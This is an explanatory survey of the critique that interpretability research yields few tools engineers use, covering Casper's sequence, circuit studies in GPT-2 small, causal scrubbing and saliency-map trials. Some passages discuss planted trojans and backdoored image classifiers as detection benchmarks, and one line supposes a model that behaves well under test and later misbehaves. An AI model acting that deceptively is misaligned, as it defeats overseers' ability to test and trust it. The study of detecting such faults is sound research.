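# The critique that interpretability research produced few tools useful to engineers

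## The complaint, who made it, and what it asks of a tool

Interpretability research tries to describe, in terms a person can follow, how trained machine learning models compute their outputs. Jacovi's database of interpretability papers held 5,199 entries by early 2023. In 2022 and 2023, several researchers, some of whom worked on interpretability themselves, complained that the field had produced few tools that engineers would use to find or fix faults in a model.

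A neural network takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, as a list of numbers and passes it through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds them up, applies a simple function to the sum and sends the result to the next layer. The units' results for a particular input are called activations. Training sets the weights, often millions or billions of them, by adjusting them a little at a time until the network gives the right outputs on the training examples. An engineer can therefore read every weight and activation in a finished network and still not know which of them matter for telling a dog from a wolf.

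The usual check on a model is a test set, made up of examples held back from training. A model can score well on it and still have a fault, because the test set may share the biases of the training data or lack the inputs that trigger the fault. Interpretability could, in principle, help engineers find faults without knowing beforehand what they are. The critics accepted this, but argued that the research had produced few tools engineers could use.

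### The main kinds of method

A saliency map colours each pixel or word of the input according to how much it influenced a single decision. The usual method is to calculate how much the output would change if that pixel or word changed slightly. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, counted saliency maps among "post-hoc" interpretations, which may explain a prediction without revealing the mechanism behind it.

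In feature synthesis, a researcher picks a unit in the network and has an optimiser alter an image, often starting from noise, to maximise that unit's activation. The resulting image suggests what the unit responds to. Because the optimiser isn't limited to a collection of photographs, it can reveal responses that no available photograph would trigger.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to find out whether they carry some piece of information, such as the language of a text. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. Researchers can test use directly with ablation, in which they delete or overwrite part of the network, run it again and see which behaviour breaks. The results can be hard to interpret, because the effect of removing one unit may depend on which others are still in place.

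A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that a researcher believes carries out one task. Researchers who study circuits combine ablation, synthesis and other methods, hoping to describe the steps the network takes in a form close to a program. This work is the core of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to recover the algorithm a network runs.

Much of this work is harder because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large learned dictionary. The main difference from a probe is that nobody names the features in advance, so a person or another model must then work out what each one represents. Sparse autoencoders came into wide use only after the main critiques had appeared.

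### Three critiques and their ancestors

*Toward Transparent AI*, a survey first posted in July 2022 by Räuker, Ho, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (the last two at MIT), reviewed more than 300 works on explaining the internal parts of networks. They judged that "interpretability research produces few tools and insights that are useful in the real world", and they called for a shift toward engineering: finding faults, fixing them, and testing methods on shared benchmarks. The survey leaves out saliency maps drawn on inputs and all methods that treat the model as a black box, so the criticism applies to work on weights, units, circuits and internal representations. Still, they thought a number of techniques had already proved useful for debugging, and they wanted the field to grow.

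Casper carried the argument further on his own. On 9 February 2023, under the name scasper (2023), he published *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*, the first of twelve posts. It argued that interpretability research, inside AI safety and outside it, was "not very productive" and might well remain so. He admitted in the next sentence that the wording was bait. He was then a doctoral student under Hadfield-Menell, working on interpretability and adversarial inputs, which are built to make a model fail. He has stayed close to the people he criticised, and co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long list of unsolved questions, with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

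Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had taught interpretability and steered students toward it, published the sharpest of the three critiques, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, on 17 August 2023. He reviewed Neel Nanda's list of twenty ways interpretability might reduce the dangers of advanced AI and rejected most of them. Whatever one wanted to do with interpretability, he wrote, "it is probably better to do it without it". He limited his criticism to deep learning models like GPT and did not address the explanation of small models. He credited Casper's sequence as the starting point for his investigation, but Casper asked interpretability researchers to work differently, whereas Segerie wanted many of the junior ones to work on something else. Reviewing his post later, he conceded that some of its claims were wrong. He still thought the quoted claim was basically right,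 though he now put it in his "unsure" band, between 30% and 70%.

Earlier work had raised similar concerns. Lipton had complained that researchers' motives for wanting interpretability were "diverse and discordant", and Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, had proposed sorting evaluations by whether they use a real application, human subjects or a formal proxy for interpretability. Miller, in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), observed that most work relied on the researchers' own intuition of a good explanation. Rudin (2018) urged engineers in high-stakes settings to use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones, and Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2019), argued that interpretability is usually a means to an end that people might reach in other ways.

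### What counts as a good tool

The claim that a field has produced few useful tools requires a standard of usefulness. Casper supplied one by sorting the ways researchers evaluate an interpretation into three grades, which he illustrated with a single neuron in an image classifier.

Suppose a researcher synthesises the image that most excites a neuron, thinks it looks like dogs, and announces a dog neuron. This is evaluation by intuition, which in Casper's view presents a hypothesis as a conclusion. Suppose she then runs photographs through the network and finds that the neuron responds more consistently to dogs than to other things. This is a real test, since it could have failed, but Casper graded it weak and ad hoc. A neuron that correlates with dogs may be doing something more complicated, and nobody has yet done anything useful with the interpretation. Now suppose she ablates the neuron,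 and the network can no longer classify dogs, even in images unlike those it trained on, but does as well as before on everything else. Casper thought an engineer should take an interest only after a result like this.

Casper rejected the lower grades partly because of what they encourage. People get better at whatever they measure, and a measure that becomes a target tends to stop measuring what it should (Goodhart's law). If the test is whether an explanation looks sensible to its author, the field will drift toward methods that explain simple mechanisms and do well on chosen examples, while a safety engineer needs methods that work in the average or the worst case. Ad hoc tests have a similar weakness when each paper uses its own, because researchers can pick the measure that favors their method. Casper included an earlier paper of his own in this criticism.

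For the top grade he allowed three kinds of task:

- predicting how a model will behave on new inputs, for instance by designing inputs that make it fail or by discovering a trojan (a behaviour planted in a model that a specific trigger sets off);
- controlling the model through edits that the interpretation guides, such as removing a trojan;
- replacing the model, or a part of it that does something nontrivial, with a simpler system recovered from it, such as a decision tree or an ordinary program.

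Casper held that these three categories cover every possibility, since one can work with a system's inputs, work on the system, or get rid of it. That seems a little too neat. Räuker and colleagues had listed other reasons for wanting interpretability, including deciding who is responsible when a system does harm and learning new facts about a subject from a model that has mastered it, and neither fits easily into the three categories. Casper's standard for a useful tool is not especially high, though. When a reader asked whether useful tools might also speed up dangerous capabilities, he answered that by engineering relevance he mostly meant "stuff like fairly simple debugging work".

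The last step of the dog example, ablating the neuron, shows that the interpretation supports an edit. It does not show that interpreting neurons was the right way to stop a network from recognizing dogs, since a short round of further training might have done the same with less effort. Casper therefore also asked that a tool be competitive with other ways of doing the same task, and he had explained why with a parable in *EIS II*, the second post of the sequence.

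The parable starts from a real failure in 2015, when users found that a Google image system often labelled Black people as gorillas. Two invented researchers try to fix it. Alice, an expert in mechanistic interpretability, works to identify the neurons and weights that process human and gorilla faces, and writes a paper with five kinds of evidence for her explanation. Another researcher then edits the model as the explanation suggests, and it begins labelling many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks through the training data and notices that it includes few Black people. He proposes retraining on a more representative dataset, which mostly solves the problem without side effects.

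Casper's moral was that nobody should grade different classes of solution "each on different curves". To an engineer, a test-set score, a remark about a biased dataset and a hypothesis about a circuit are all information about a model, and the best is the one that helps most, even if it took little ingenuity. The parable cannot show how often Alice loses to Bob, because its author decides who wins. (According to a commenter on *EIS II*, Google had in fact done neither thing as of 2018, and had instead stopped the system from labelling anything a gorilla.) The parable is useful as a rule for reading experiments. If a result shows an interpretability method working but no simpler method was tried on the same problem, it doesn't show which would help an engineer more.

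Two objections came up at once. Another commenter argued that early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in almost every respect and deserved to be judged more leniently while they matured. That is fair, but it does not settle how long the leniency should last. Casper himself raised the other objection, that mechanistic methods might be the only ones able to catch a model that behaves well under test and waits to misbehave. He replied that many harms from AI involve no such deception, and that mechanistic interpretability was not the only approach even to those that do. Still, in a May 2023 interview with Daniel Filan for the AXRP podcast, he included interpretability in a small set of approaches that could characterise failures ordinary testing would almost never reveal.

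### The charges

Across the three texts the complaint breaks down into six charges.

1. **Cherry-picked examples.** Researchers present the neurons, circuits and images on which a method works best. Räuker and colleagues asked them to report results on parts of the network chosen at random, or chosen by someone trying to make the method fail.
2. **Toy tasks.** Much of the work studies small networks, or problems whose solution a person could write down unaided. Casper's objection was that nobody needs deep learning for such problems, so success on them may not carry over to the failures that matter.
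3. **Dependence on expert labour.** Specialists have spent many hours explaining how a network does something very simple. The critics wanted people to screen explanations that a machine proposes.
4. **No benchmarks.** The field had no widely accepted test on which to compare methods, nothing like the ImageNet dataset that drove progress in image classification during the 2010s.
5. **Losing to simple baselines.** When someone runs a simpler method on the same task, it does as well or better. This is Bob's victory over Alice, and Segerie made it into a general rule.
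6. **No practical use.** Engineers working on real systems rarely use the tools.

The charges differ in kind, so evidence for one may not support another. Cherry-picking, toy tasks, reliance on expert labour and missing benchmarks are faults in how people do the research. A field could have all four and still have produced a good tool whose quality nobody had measured. Whether the tools lose to baselines, and whether engineers use them, are questions about the tools. A tool could also beat the baselines and go unused, since an engineer may ignore a good method out of habit or because it costs too much to run.

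Casper objected to how much of the field's effort went to research without an immediate application. In his opening post he allowed that purely exploratory work is good and necessary, and later in the sequence he remarked that engineers do it all the time. He gave Filan three reasons for pushing applications. Powerful systems might arrive soon, and people would then need working tools. Most interpretability research in AI safety already aimed at basic understanding, so a push toward applications would make the field more balanced. Applications also give a signal, if a muddled one, of whether the field is making progress, which open-ended exploration does not. He added that people had been making much the same case for basic science since about 2017 without, in his view, any remarkable progress. He thought some interpretability tools could already compete with other methods at diagnosing faults,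 but he told Filan that such work was "the exception a bit more than the rule".

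## What reviews of published papers found

A critic can look for cherry-picking, toy tasks, reliance on expert labour and missing benchmarks by reading papers. Casper did most of the reading behind the critiques, first with his co-authors on the survey and then alone. Later researchers have revisited some of the same work, in one case the same circuit.

### The survey of 300 works

Räuker and colleagues sorted the literature by the part of a network that each method explains: single weights, single neurons, subnetworks, or the representations of whole layers. Circuits, which are central to the argument within AI safety, took up one of the survey's 21 subsections, so its criticisms cover a much wider field than mechanistic interpretability.

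They cited twelve works as evidence that certain methods do well on only a fraction of examples. They worried that cherry-picking the best cases would inflate results and, as Casper also later worried, steer the field toward methods that can explain only simple computations.

They complained that researchers often test at small scale on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where a simpler model that anyone can read might replace the network. One example was the capsule network, in which each small group of neurons represents one feature. It performed impressively on MNIST, but nobody had made it competitive beyond CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs.

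They also thought that researchers very often mistake hypotheses for conclusions, and that a great many papers stop at inspecting a method's output. They added that even a proper test validates an interpretation only for the kind of data used in the test, which matters for the circuit work below.

For circuits, their remedy of random or adversarial selection would mean explaining neurons the researcher did not choose, or finding the circuit for a subtask not chosen for its convenience. The paper should also report where the method fails. As a benchmark, they suggested asking people to find flaws that someone else had put into a network, and Casper and others soon tried this with trojans.

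The survey classified papers by method but did not score them, so its description of cherry-picking as "pervasive" is an impression based on wide reading, with no count that a sceptic could check.

### Four papers from one conference

In his sequence, Casper tried to give a less selective picture by reading all four NeurIPS 2021 papers with "interpretability" in the title. NeurIPS is a large machine learning conference, and 2021 was the most recent year with a full list of accepted papers available.

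Kong and Chaudhuri measured how much each training example influences a type of image-generating model. They checked that each example came out as highly influential for itself, showed pairs of similar-looking images, and found that their method flagged unusual inputs slightly more often than ordinary ones. Arenas and colleagues devised a logical language for stating properties of a model and timed it on decision trees. Casper granted that their aims were theoretical, but he quoted a reviewer who could not imagine anyone using it. Pan and colleagues sped up image models by skipping redundant patches. They called the remaining patches an "obviously" better saliency map, but Casper did not find this obvious. Ismail and colleagues trained networks to give cleaner saliency maps and scored the maps numerically, but they compared their method only with a random baseline and did not discuss earlier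 work that had used the same kind of training to make networks harder to fool.

Casper judged that none of the four papers had evaluated a method in a way an engineer would find compelling. To his credit, he said he had tried no other selection rule, but four papers are weak evidence. If half of all such papers met his standard, a sample of four would still contain none that did about one time in sixteen. If a quarter met it, this would happen about one time in three. The sample counts against the idea that most interpretability papers at NeurIPS offered engineers something, but it gives little indication of whether the true share is 2% or 30%. Casper was also the only judge, and he had already made up his mind about the field. The four papers deal with training data, decision trees and saliency maps, which the survey had left out, so they provide no evidence about circuits.

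### The mechanistic papers

Casper reviewed what he considered the key papers in the circuits research that grew out of the online journal *Distill*, and said that at least one of his criticisms applied to each.

The earliest paper was *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah and colleagues, which used feature synthesis to study the units of an image classifier. It presented synthesised images for one neuron and argued that the neuron responded to cats, foxes and the hoods of cars. Casper thought the hoods looked more like pool tables. He also accused the paper of cherry-picking, because its images were very clear while those he found by browsing at random through a public collection, OpenAI Microscope, were much murkier. In his experience, the murky ones are typical. The paper checked its synthesised images against the photographs that excited the neuron most, and Casper asked why it did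 not use the photographs alone. In one trial with human subjects, photographs had been more helpful than synthesised images. A reader pointed out that the paper includes cases where several neurons fire on similar photographs and only the synthesised images show which aspect each responds to. Casper accepted the point, but still wanted the method tested on a task.

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues moved from single neurons to circuits in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. They examined the weights connecting curve-detecting neurons to earlier neurons and described how the network builds the curve detectors from those earlier neurons. Casper called this a great hypothesis but a risky way to reach a conclusion, because a large network contains so many subnetworks that a few will look meaningful by luck, and the paper did not account for the number of candidates. *Curve Detectors*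 (2020), by Cammarata and colleagues, examined the same kind of neuron at much greater length. Casper thought this work thorough enough to leave "little room for plausible doubt", but objected that anyone would have guessed that the network detects edges from pixels and curves from edges.

Elhage and colleagues (2021) and Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer moves information between the words of a text through attention heads, small units that each select which earlier words to read from and what to copy. The researchers described one kind, called the induction head. Suppose "Harry Potter" has already occurred in a text and "Harry" comes up again. Another head has already marked "Potter" as a word that followed "Harry". At the second "Harry", the induction head finds the marked word and makes "Potter" more likely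 to come next. Casper noted that a two-state machine could do this. He also noted that the researchers examined induction heads directly in small models but relied mostly on correlation and analogy in large ones, plus some interventions whose evidence they themselves described as weak.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, and worked out its algorithm. Casper classed this as a toy task too. His general objection was that nobody needs deep learning where a person could think up the mechanism, which applies better to the curve detectors than to modular addition. The task is trivial, but most people would not have written down the network's solution, which represents the numbers as angles and adds them with trigonometric identities. The model's small size is still a fair criticism.

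Casper also suspected that a group might have tried many tasks and written up the one that worked. None of these tasks seemed especially important for safety, and he said the papers gave no details about how researchers chose them.

### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

Casper's most concrete criticism concerned a paper on a real language model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They asked how it completes a sentence that opens with "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", and the model prefers it to "John" 99.3% of the time. They claimed that the network carries out a three-step rule:

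1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

"Interpretability in the Wild" identifies 26 attention heads that account for most of GPT-2 small's ability to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The main method was to run a second sentence with three unrelated names through the network, substitute one head's output from that run into the first run, and measure how far the model's preference for "Mary" fell. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use this to steer a third group, the name movers, away from "John", and the name movers copy the name they attend to instead.

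"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its 26-head circuit by replacing the output of everything else in the model with its average, so that only the circuit could respond to the names. It measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The full model averaged 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, reaching 87% of the full model's score.

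Casper applied the rule to his own example, which begins "Alice reminded Bob that it was Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wanted roller skates." Bob then gives roller skates to someone, and the model must supply the name. Bob and Charlie have each been named twice by that point, so the rule discards both and leaves Alice. The right answer is Charlie, and GPT-2 small answered Charlie when Casper ran the example through it.

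A single counterexample sentence is enough to show that the rule is not a general account of how the model identifies indirect objects. This does not contradict the measurements of Wang and colleagues, who had said that their sentences came from 15 templates with two names each. The problem is that the task's name describes something broader than the task they tested. Casper was less fair in saying that papers like this gave no account of why they chose their tasks. Wang and colleagues said they chose theirs because it is linguistically meaningful and "admits an interpretable algorithm". That somewhat supports his larger complaint, since they chose the problem partly because a person could already state a solution.

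They were also frank about what they had missed. When they knocked out all the name movers, performance dropped by only 5%, because eight other heads took over the job. This led them to a stricter test, which they called completeness. If a circuit really contains everything the model uses, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should hurt both equally. With *F* for the average logit difference, *C* for the circuit, *M* for the model and *K* for the removed heads, the gap

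$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should stay small whatever *K* is. For random choices of *K* it did. When they searched for the worst *K*, the gap reached 3.09, which is 87% of the original score. A cruder circuit that they had built for comparison did about as badly under that search.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested the sort of application that Casper asked for. If GPT-2 small relies on spotting repeated names, then repeating both names should confuse it, so the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to prompts that repeated only John's name. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate stayed below 1%. Studying the circuit had led the researchers to a real weakness, although they conceded that someone could have found such simple examples without it, and they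 did not test how quickly.

Casper praised the paper's ablation tests and said it came closest, of the papers he discussed, to doing something competitive. He thought all of these papers made fairly compelling cases for their mechanisms, but he regretted that the researchers had stopped there when they could have gone on to debugging or to implanting backdoors.

### Causal scrubbing

One reader objected that Casper had overlooked causal scrubbing, a method for evaluating interpretations without relying on intuition. Redwood Research, the AI safety group where Wang and colleagues worked, had published it in 2022.

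In the indirect-object paper, Wang and colleagues believed that the heads that notice a repeated name pass on its position, not which name it is. They replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that had different names in the same positions, and almost nothing changed. When the replacement outputs came from sentences with a different position signal, the model's preference for the right name fell sharply. Causal scrubbing applies the same logic to a whole explanation at once. Researchers state which parts of the network matter and what information each part carries. They then replace each part's activation with its activation on another input that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. For parts that supposedly don't matter, any input will do. The explanation passes the test if the model still performs as before, but if performance collapses, the explanation has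 left something out.

Casper called this highly valuable, with two reservations. First, it tests hypotheses but does not supply them, and he thought supplying them was the hard part of mechanistic interpretability, akin to getting a computer to write a program from examples of what the program does. Second, some researchers find their hypotheses by removing whatever the network can do without, which he argued is a form of compression. Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) got networks with random weights to perform a task just by deleting the interfering weights, so a subnetwork may do a task on its own without doing it inside the full network. Casper asked his readers whether this could explain the indirect-object result.

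### The circuit on other sentences

Two years later, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) came close to answering him in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They gave the original circuit sentences that repeat Mary's name as well as John's, on which the three-step rule should fail. For each type of sentence, they compared the logit difference of the full model with that of the circuit alone, over 200 prompts. A ratio of 1 would mean the circuit matches the model.

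| Type of sentence | Full model | Circuit alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice (the original) | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model's confidence falls as the name Mary is repeated, while the circuit's confidence barely changes. On the hardest sentences, the circuit does more than twice as well as the model it is supposed to explain.

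Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test a circuit. In the original sentences, the heads that detect repetition needed input only from the second "John", so the circuit includes that connection and the test cuts off the rest. In the new sentences, the test therefore cuts off the second "Mary" too. This leaves only one repeated name that the circuit can detect, and that name is always the wrong answer. In the full model, one of the heads that steer the name movers splits its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", so the model does not clearly favor either name.

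This is close to what Casper feared, a subnetwork that succeeds in isolation for reasons that don't apply inside the model. But when Nainani and colleagues searched again for the circuits that handle the new sentences, they found all the original heads, with some extra connections from the added words. The two new circuits shared 92% and 85% of their connections with the old one, which they took as a sign that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The list of heads does seem to hold up, but the three-step rule, which was the part a person could understand and use, does not.

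*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to re-analyze the task. Its results also matched the original account of the heads, but it found subtle differences between sentences that name Mary first and sentences that name John first, which earlier work had grouped together. Researchers still use the narrow version of the task. For example, the dataset in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) consists of template sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object.

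### What researchers have claimed since

By 2025 interpretability research had moved beyond toy models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They built a substitute for it that replaced its neurons with 30 million features, most of them easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model appeared to identify Texas first and then Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

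Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and warned that this was hard to quantify. They described the paper's cases as a biased sample of successes, and said that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. When they studied whether the model plans its rhymes in advance, they found features for the planned word in about half of the poems they examined.

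The researchers still cherry-picked, but they now said so and gave a rough figure for it, which is part of what Räuker and colleagues had asked for. But they did not draw the prompts at random from real use, and "satisfying" was their own judgement, the kind of standard Casper had ranked lowest. Their experiments on the model itself go further than that judgement. They also disagreed with Casper about how to judge such work, and thought qualitative investigations were "ultimately the best judge of a method's value", as people judge a microscope by what it lets them discover.

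In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined whether papers' claims go beyond their evidence. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026 and graded them on a scale with three levels. The lowest is correlation, for example when a probe can read some property from a layer. The second is the effect of an intervention such as ablation. The highest covers what would have happened in a particular case had something been different and, in their scheme, also claims that a mechanism is the only one. They graded each paper's method and then its wording. Phrases such as "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" counted as the highest level, so a paper that ablated some heads and announced "the circuit" had a gap of one level between its method and its wording.

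Of the 185 claims Joshi and colleagues could score, 53.5% had a gap, and 12.4% had a gap of two rungs. The figure was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it. But it does depend on the coding. When they ignored gaps that rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb, the share fell to 47%. They also graded "may encode" the same as "encodes", to capture what a hurried reader might take away. They warned against citing the rate as evidence that findings in the field are untrustworthy.

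Language models did most of the grading. Claude Opus 4.5 made the first pass, then seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, repeated it with the same instructions. Their agreement on the size of the gap was 0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The results still suggest a difference between types of paper. On average, 64% of claims had a gap in the 16 papers on discovering circuits, compared with 35% in the seven on applied or production uses. Joshi and colleagues singled out one applied paper, on probes in a production setting, as a good example of careful wording. They thought papers with an engineering purpose tend to claim the right amount because they report how well a system works and have less need for words like "represents". However, the applied group is small, and Joshi and colleagues did not draw the sample at random.

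## Trials comparing explanation tools with simpler aids

Readers can tell from a paper that nobody tried a simpler method, but not how well that method would have worked. Several groups have compared explanation tools with simpler aids, and most of these trials tested saliency maps. In some trials, the simpler aid was just the model's predictions.

### Maps from networks with random weights

People often judge a saliency map by eye, for example by whether it highlights the bird in a picture of a bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the map with the original after each step. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared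 its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that stays the same in both tests carries no information about what the network learned, so it is useless for debugging. The networks were Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's layers and checked whether the explanation maps changed. Two methods passed, the plain gradient (how much the output changes when a pixel changes) and GradCAM, which highlights broad regions using the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps barely changed however many layers were randomised. An edge detector, which uses no model or training data, produced very similar pictures.

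Integrated gradients, another popular method, gave a mixed result. After several rounds of randomisation a person could still make out the bird, although the ranking of the pixel values, with their signs, no longer matched the original. The method roughly multiplies the gradient by the input,

$$E(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x},$$

where $x$ is the image and $S$ the score for a class. Even if the gradient is pure noise, the product keeps the outline of the picture.

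*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed how much this result shows. It reported that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data, and it repeated the test on images with several objects, only one of which decided the label. On those images guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and, like the plain gradient, passed the test because its maps differed from a random network's. Some of the original failure may therefore come from using photographs with one prominent object, which almost any map would outline. This partly answers the criticism of the method, but an engineer with ordinary photographs still can't tell from such a map whether the network has learned anything.

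### Asking people to reject a faulty model

A map can depend on the network and still not help the person looking at it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of bug in image classifiers. For one, they pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds, and could tell empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy. For the others, they mislabelled a tenth of the training images, reset some of a network's weights, or showed a network images unlike its training images.

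The maps highlighted the sky and the bamboo, but they were much less useful for finding mislabelled examples, because the map for a mislabelled picture closely resembled the map from a network that had learned the right label.

Fifty-four people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. For a sound model, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3, depending on which of three kinds of map they saw. For a model trained on wrong labels, the medians were 1, 2 and 1, but participants overwhelmingly gave the predictions as their reason, because they had seen the model name the wrong breeds. For a model that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3, and some people still recommended it.

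Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people fail to identify defective models using the maps. This seems a little harsh for the background bug. With two of the three kinds of map, participants rated the defective model two points lower than the sound one, and most participants remarked that the map highlighted the wrong part of the picture. The study compared the three kinds of map with one another but not with predictions alone, so it doesn't show how much the maps added. The researchers also acknowledged that people might rely more on maps in a subject where they could not spot a wrong answer themselves.

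Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added the missing comparison in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate dog classifiers on the same scale. Some classifiers were sound, while others relied on a spurious signal, something that appeared with one class in the training images but had nothing to do with it. The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups and warned only one about possible spurious signals.

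Some participants saw only the predictions. Others also got a saliency map made with SmoothGrad, a list of the training images that most influenced the prediction, or the output of TCAV, which measures how far a prediction depends on a concept that the user names. The median ratings were:

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warned |
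|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had a warning and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues took this as evidence that none of the tools works when the user doesn't know what to look for. People with predictions alone would have recommended the faulty model. Without a warning, each of the three explanations lowered its rating by a point, to neutral, and the researchers marked these ratings as statistically significant. So the explanations did better than predictions alone, but only by making people unsure. People shown influential training images were just as unsure about the sound model.

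Adebayo and colleagues also tested the maps without human judges, partly on X-rays. They stamped a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained a network to estimate bone age, which learned to use the tag. On X-rays with the tag, the saliency maps highlighted it, but they also tended to highlight it for a network that did not rely on it, which would be a false alarm. On X-rays without the tag, the maps gave no reliable sign of a problem. When the signal was a blurred background instead of a tag, the maps were unreliable throughout.

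### Comparing a suspect model with ordinary ones

People may miss real differences between visualizations, so Denain and Steinhardt (2022) used a computer to compare them in *Auditing Visualizations*. They trained 12 ordinary copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, from different random starting points, and gathered 24 abnormal ones. Of the five visualization methods they tested, four were saliency methods. The fifth, called a caricature, synthesises an image to show what a layer picks up in a given photograph.

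For an image $x$, let $z$ be the suspect model's visualisation and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ those of the ordinary models. With $d$ a measure of how different two pictures look to people, the anomaly score is

$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}.$$

A score near 1 means that the suspect model's picture differs from the others about as much as they differ from one another. Denain and Steinhardt counted a model as detected if its average score over 50 images was higher than every ordinary model's average.

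The methods caught nearly all the models whose training had clearly lowered their test accuracy, for example through noise added to the images, but an engineer would have caught those from the accuracy figure. Results were mixed for models with almost normal accuracy. Caricatures detected all six models with a backdoor but only one of the four that had learned to read a class number printed on some training images. Integrated gradients detected all four of those but only one of the six with a backdoor. No method detected the three models trained without any pictures of some class, or the one trained on photographs with blurred faces.

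The backdoor result counts in favor of visualisation, because those models had lost at most one percentage point of accuracy and the fault would not have shown up in their test scores. However, the method requires a dozen sound copies of the model for comparison, which few engineers have. The failure on missing classes is partly due to the researchers' choice of input images. Fifty images drawn at random from a thousand classes have only about a one in twenty chance of including any from a particular missing class. Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the methods could pick out the inputs on which a model misbehaves. The saliency methods did so almost perfectly for backdoor triggers, but over half of all the scores, across methods and faults, were close to chance.

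### The dataset argument

Casper thought these failures followed from the kind of tool. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a saliency map explains a decision about a particular input, so it can expose a fault only if the user already has an input that triggers it. A user who has one can simply run the model on it. Methods that need a dataset also can't find faults triggered only by inputs the dataset lacks, such as an unusual combination of objects or an attacker's pattern. Casper had gone further in his sequence, writing that anything saliency methods are equipped to find could also be found by examining test inputs and looking for the features that go with a behaviour. He and his co-authors added that even on images containing the trigger, most of the 16 saliency tools they tried on trojaned images struggled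 to beat an edge detector.

It is hard to dispute that a method can't show behaviour on inputs nobody has, as the hospital tag illustrates. The claim that direct inspection does as well on the inputs one does have is weaker. In the dataset where every bird has sky behind it, a network that looks only at the sky classifies the birds correctly. Its answers don't reveal the fault, but the saliency maps highlight the sky. The researchers exposed the fault by showing the network an empty sky, but someone would have to suspect the sky before trying that test. Casper and colleagues were more careful on this point than the sequence had been, and said that inspecting the data "may be comparable to or better than" the tool.

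The argument does not apply to feature synthesis, which needs no dataset. By Casper's reasoning, feature synthesis should be one of the more valuable methods, but it did worse than photographs in the human-subject trial that Casper had cited.

### Photographs against synthesised images

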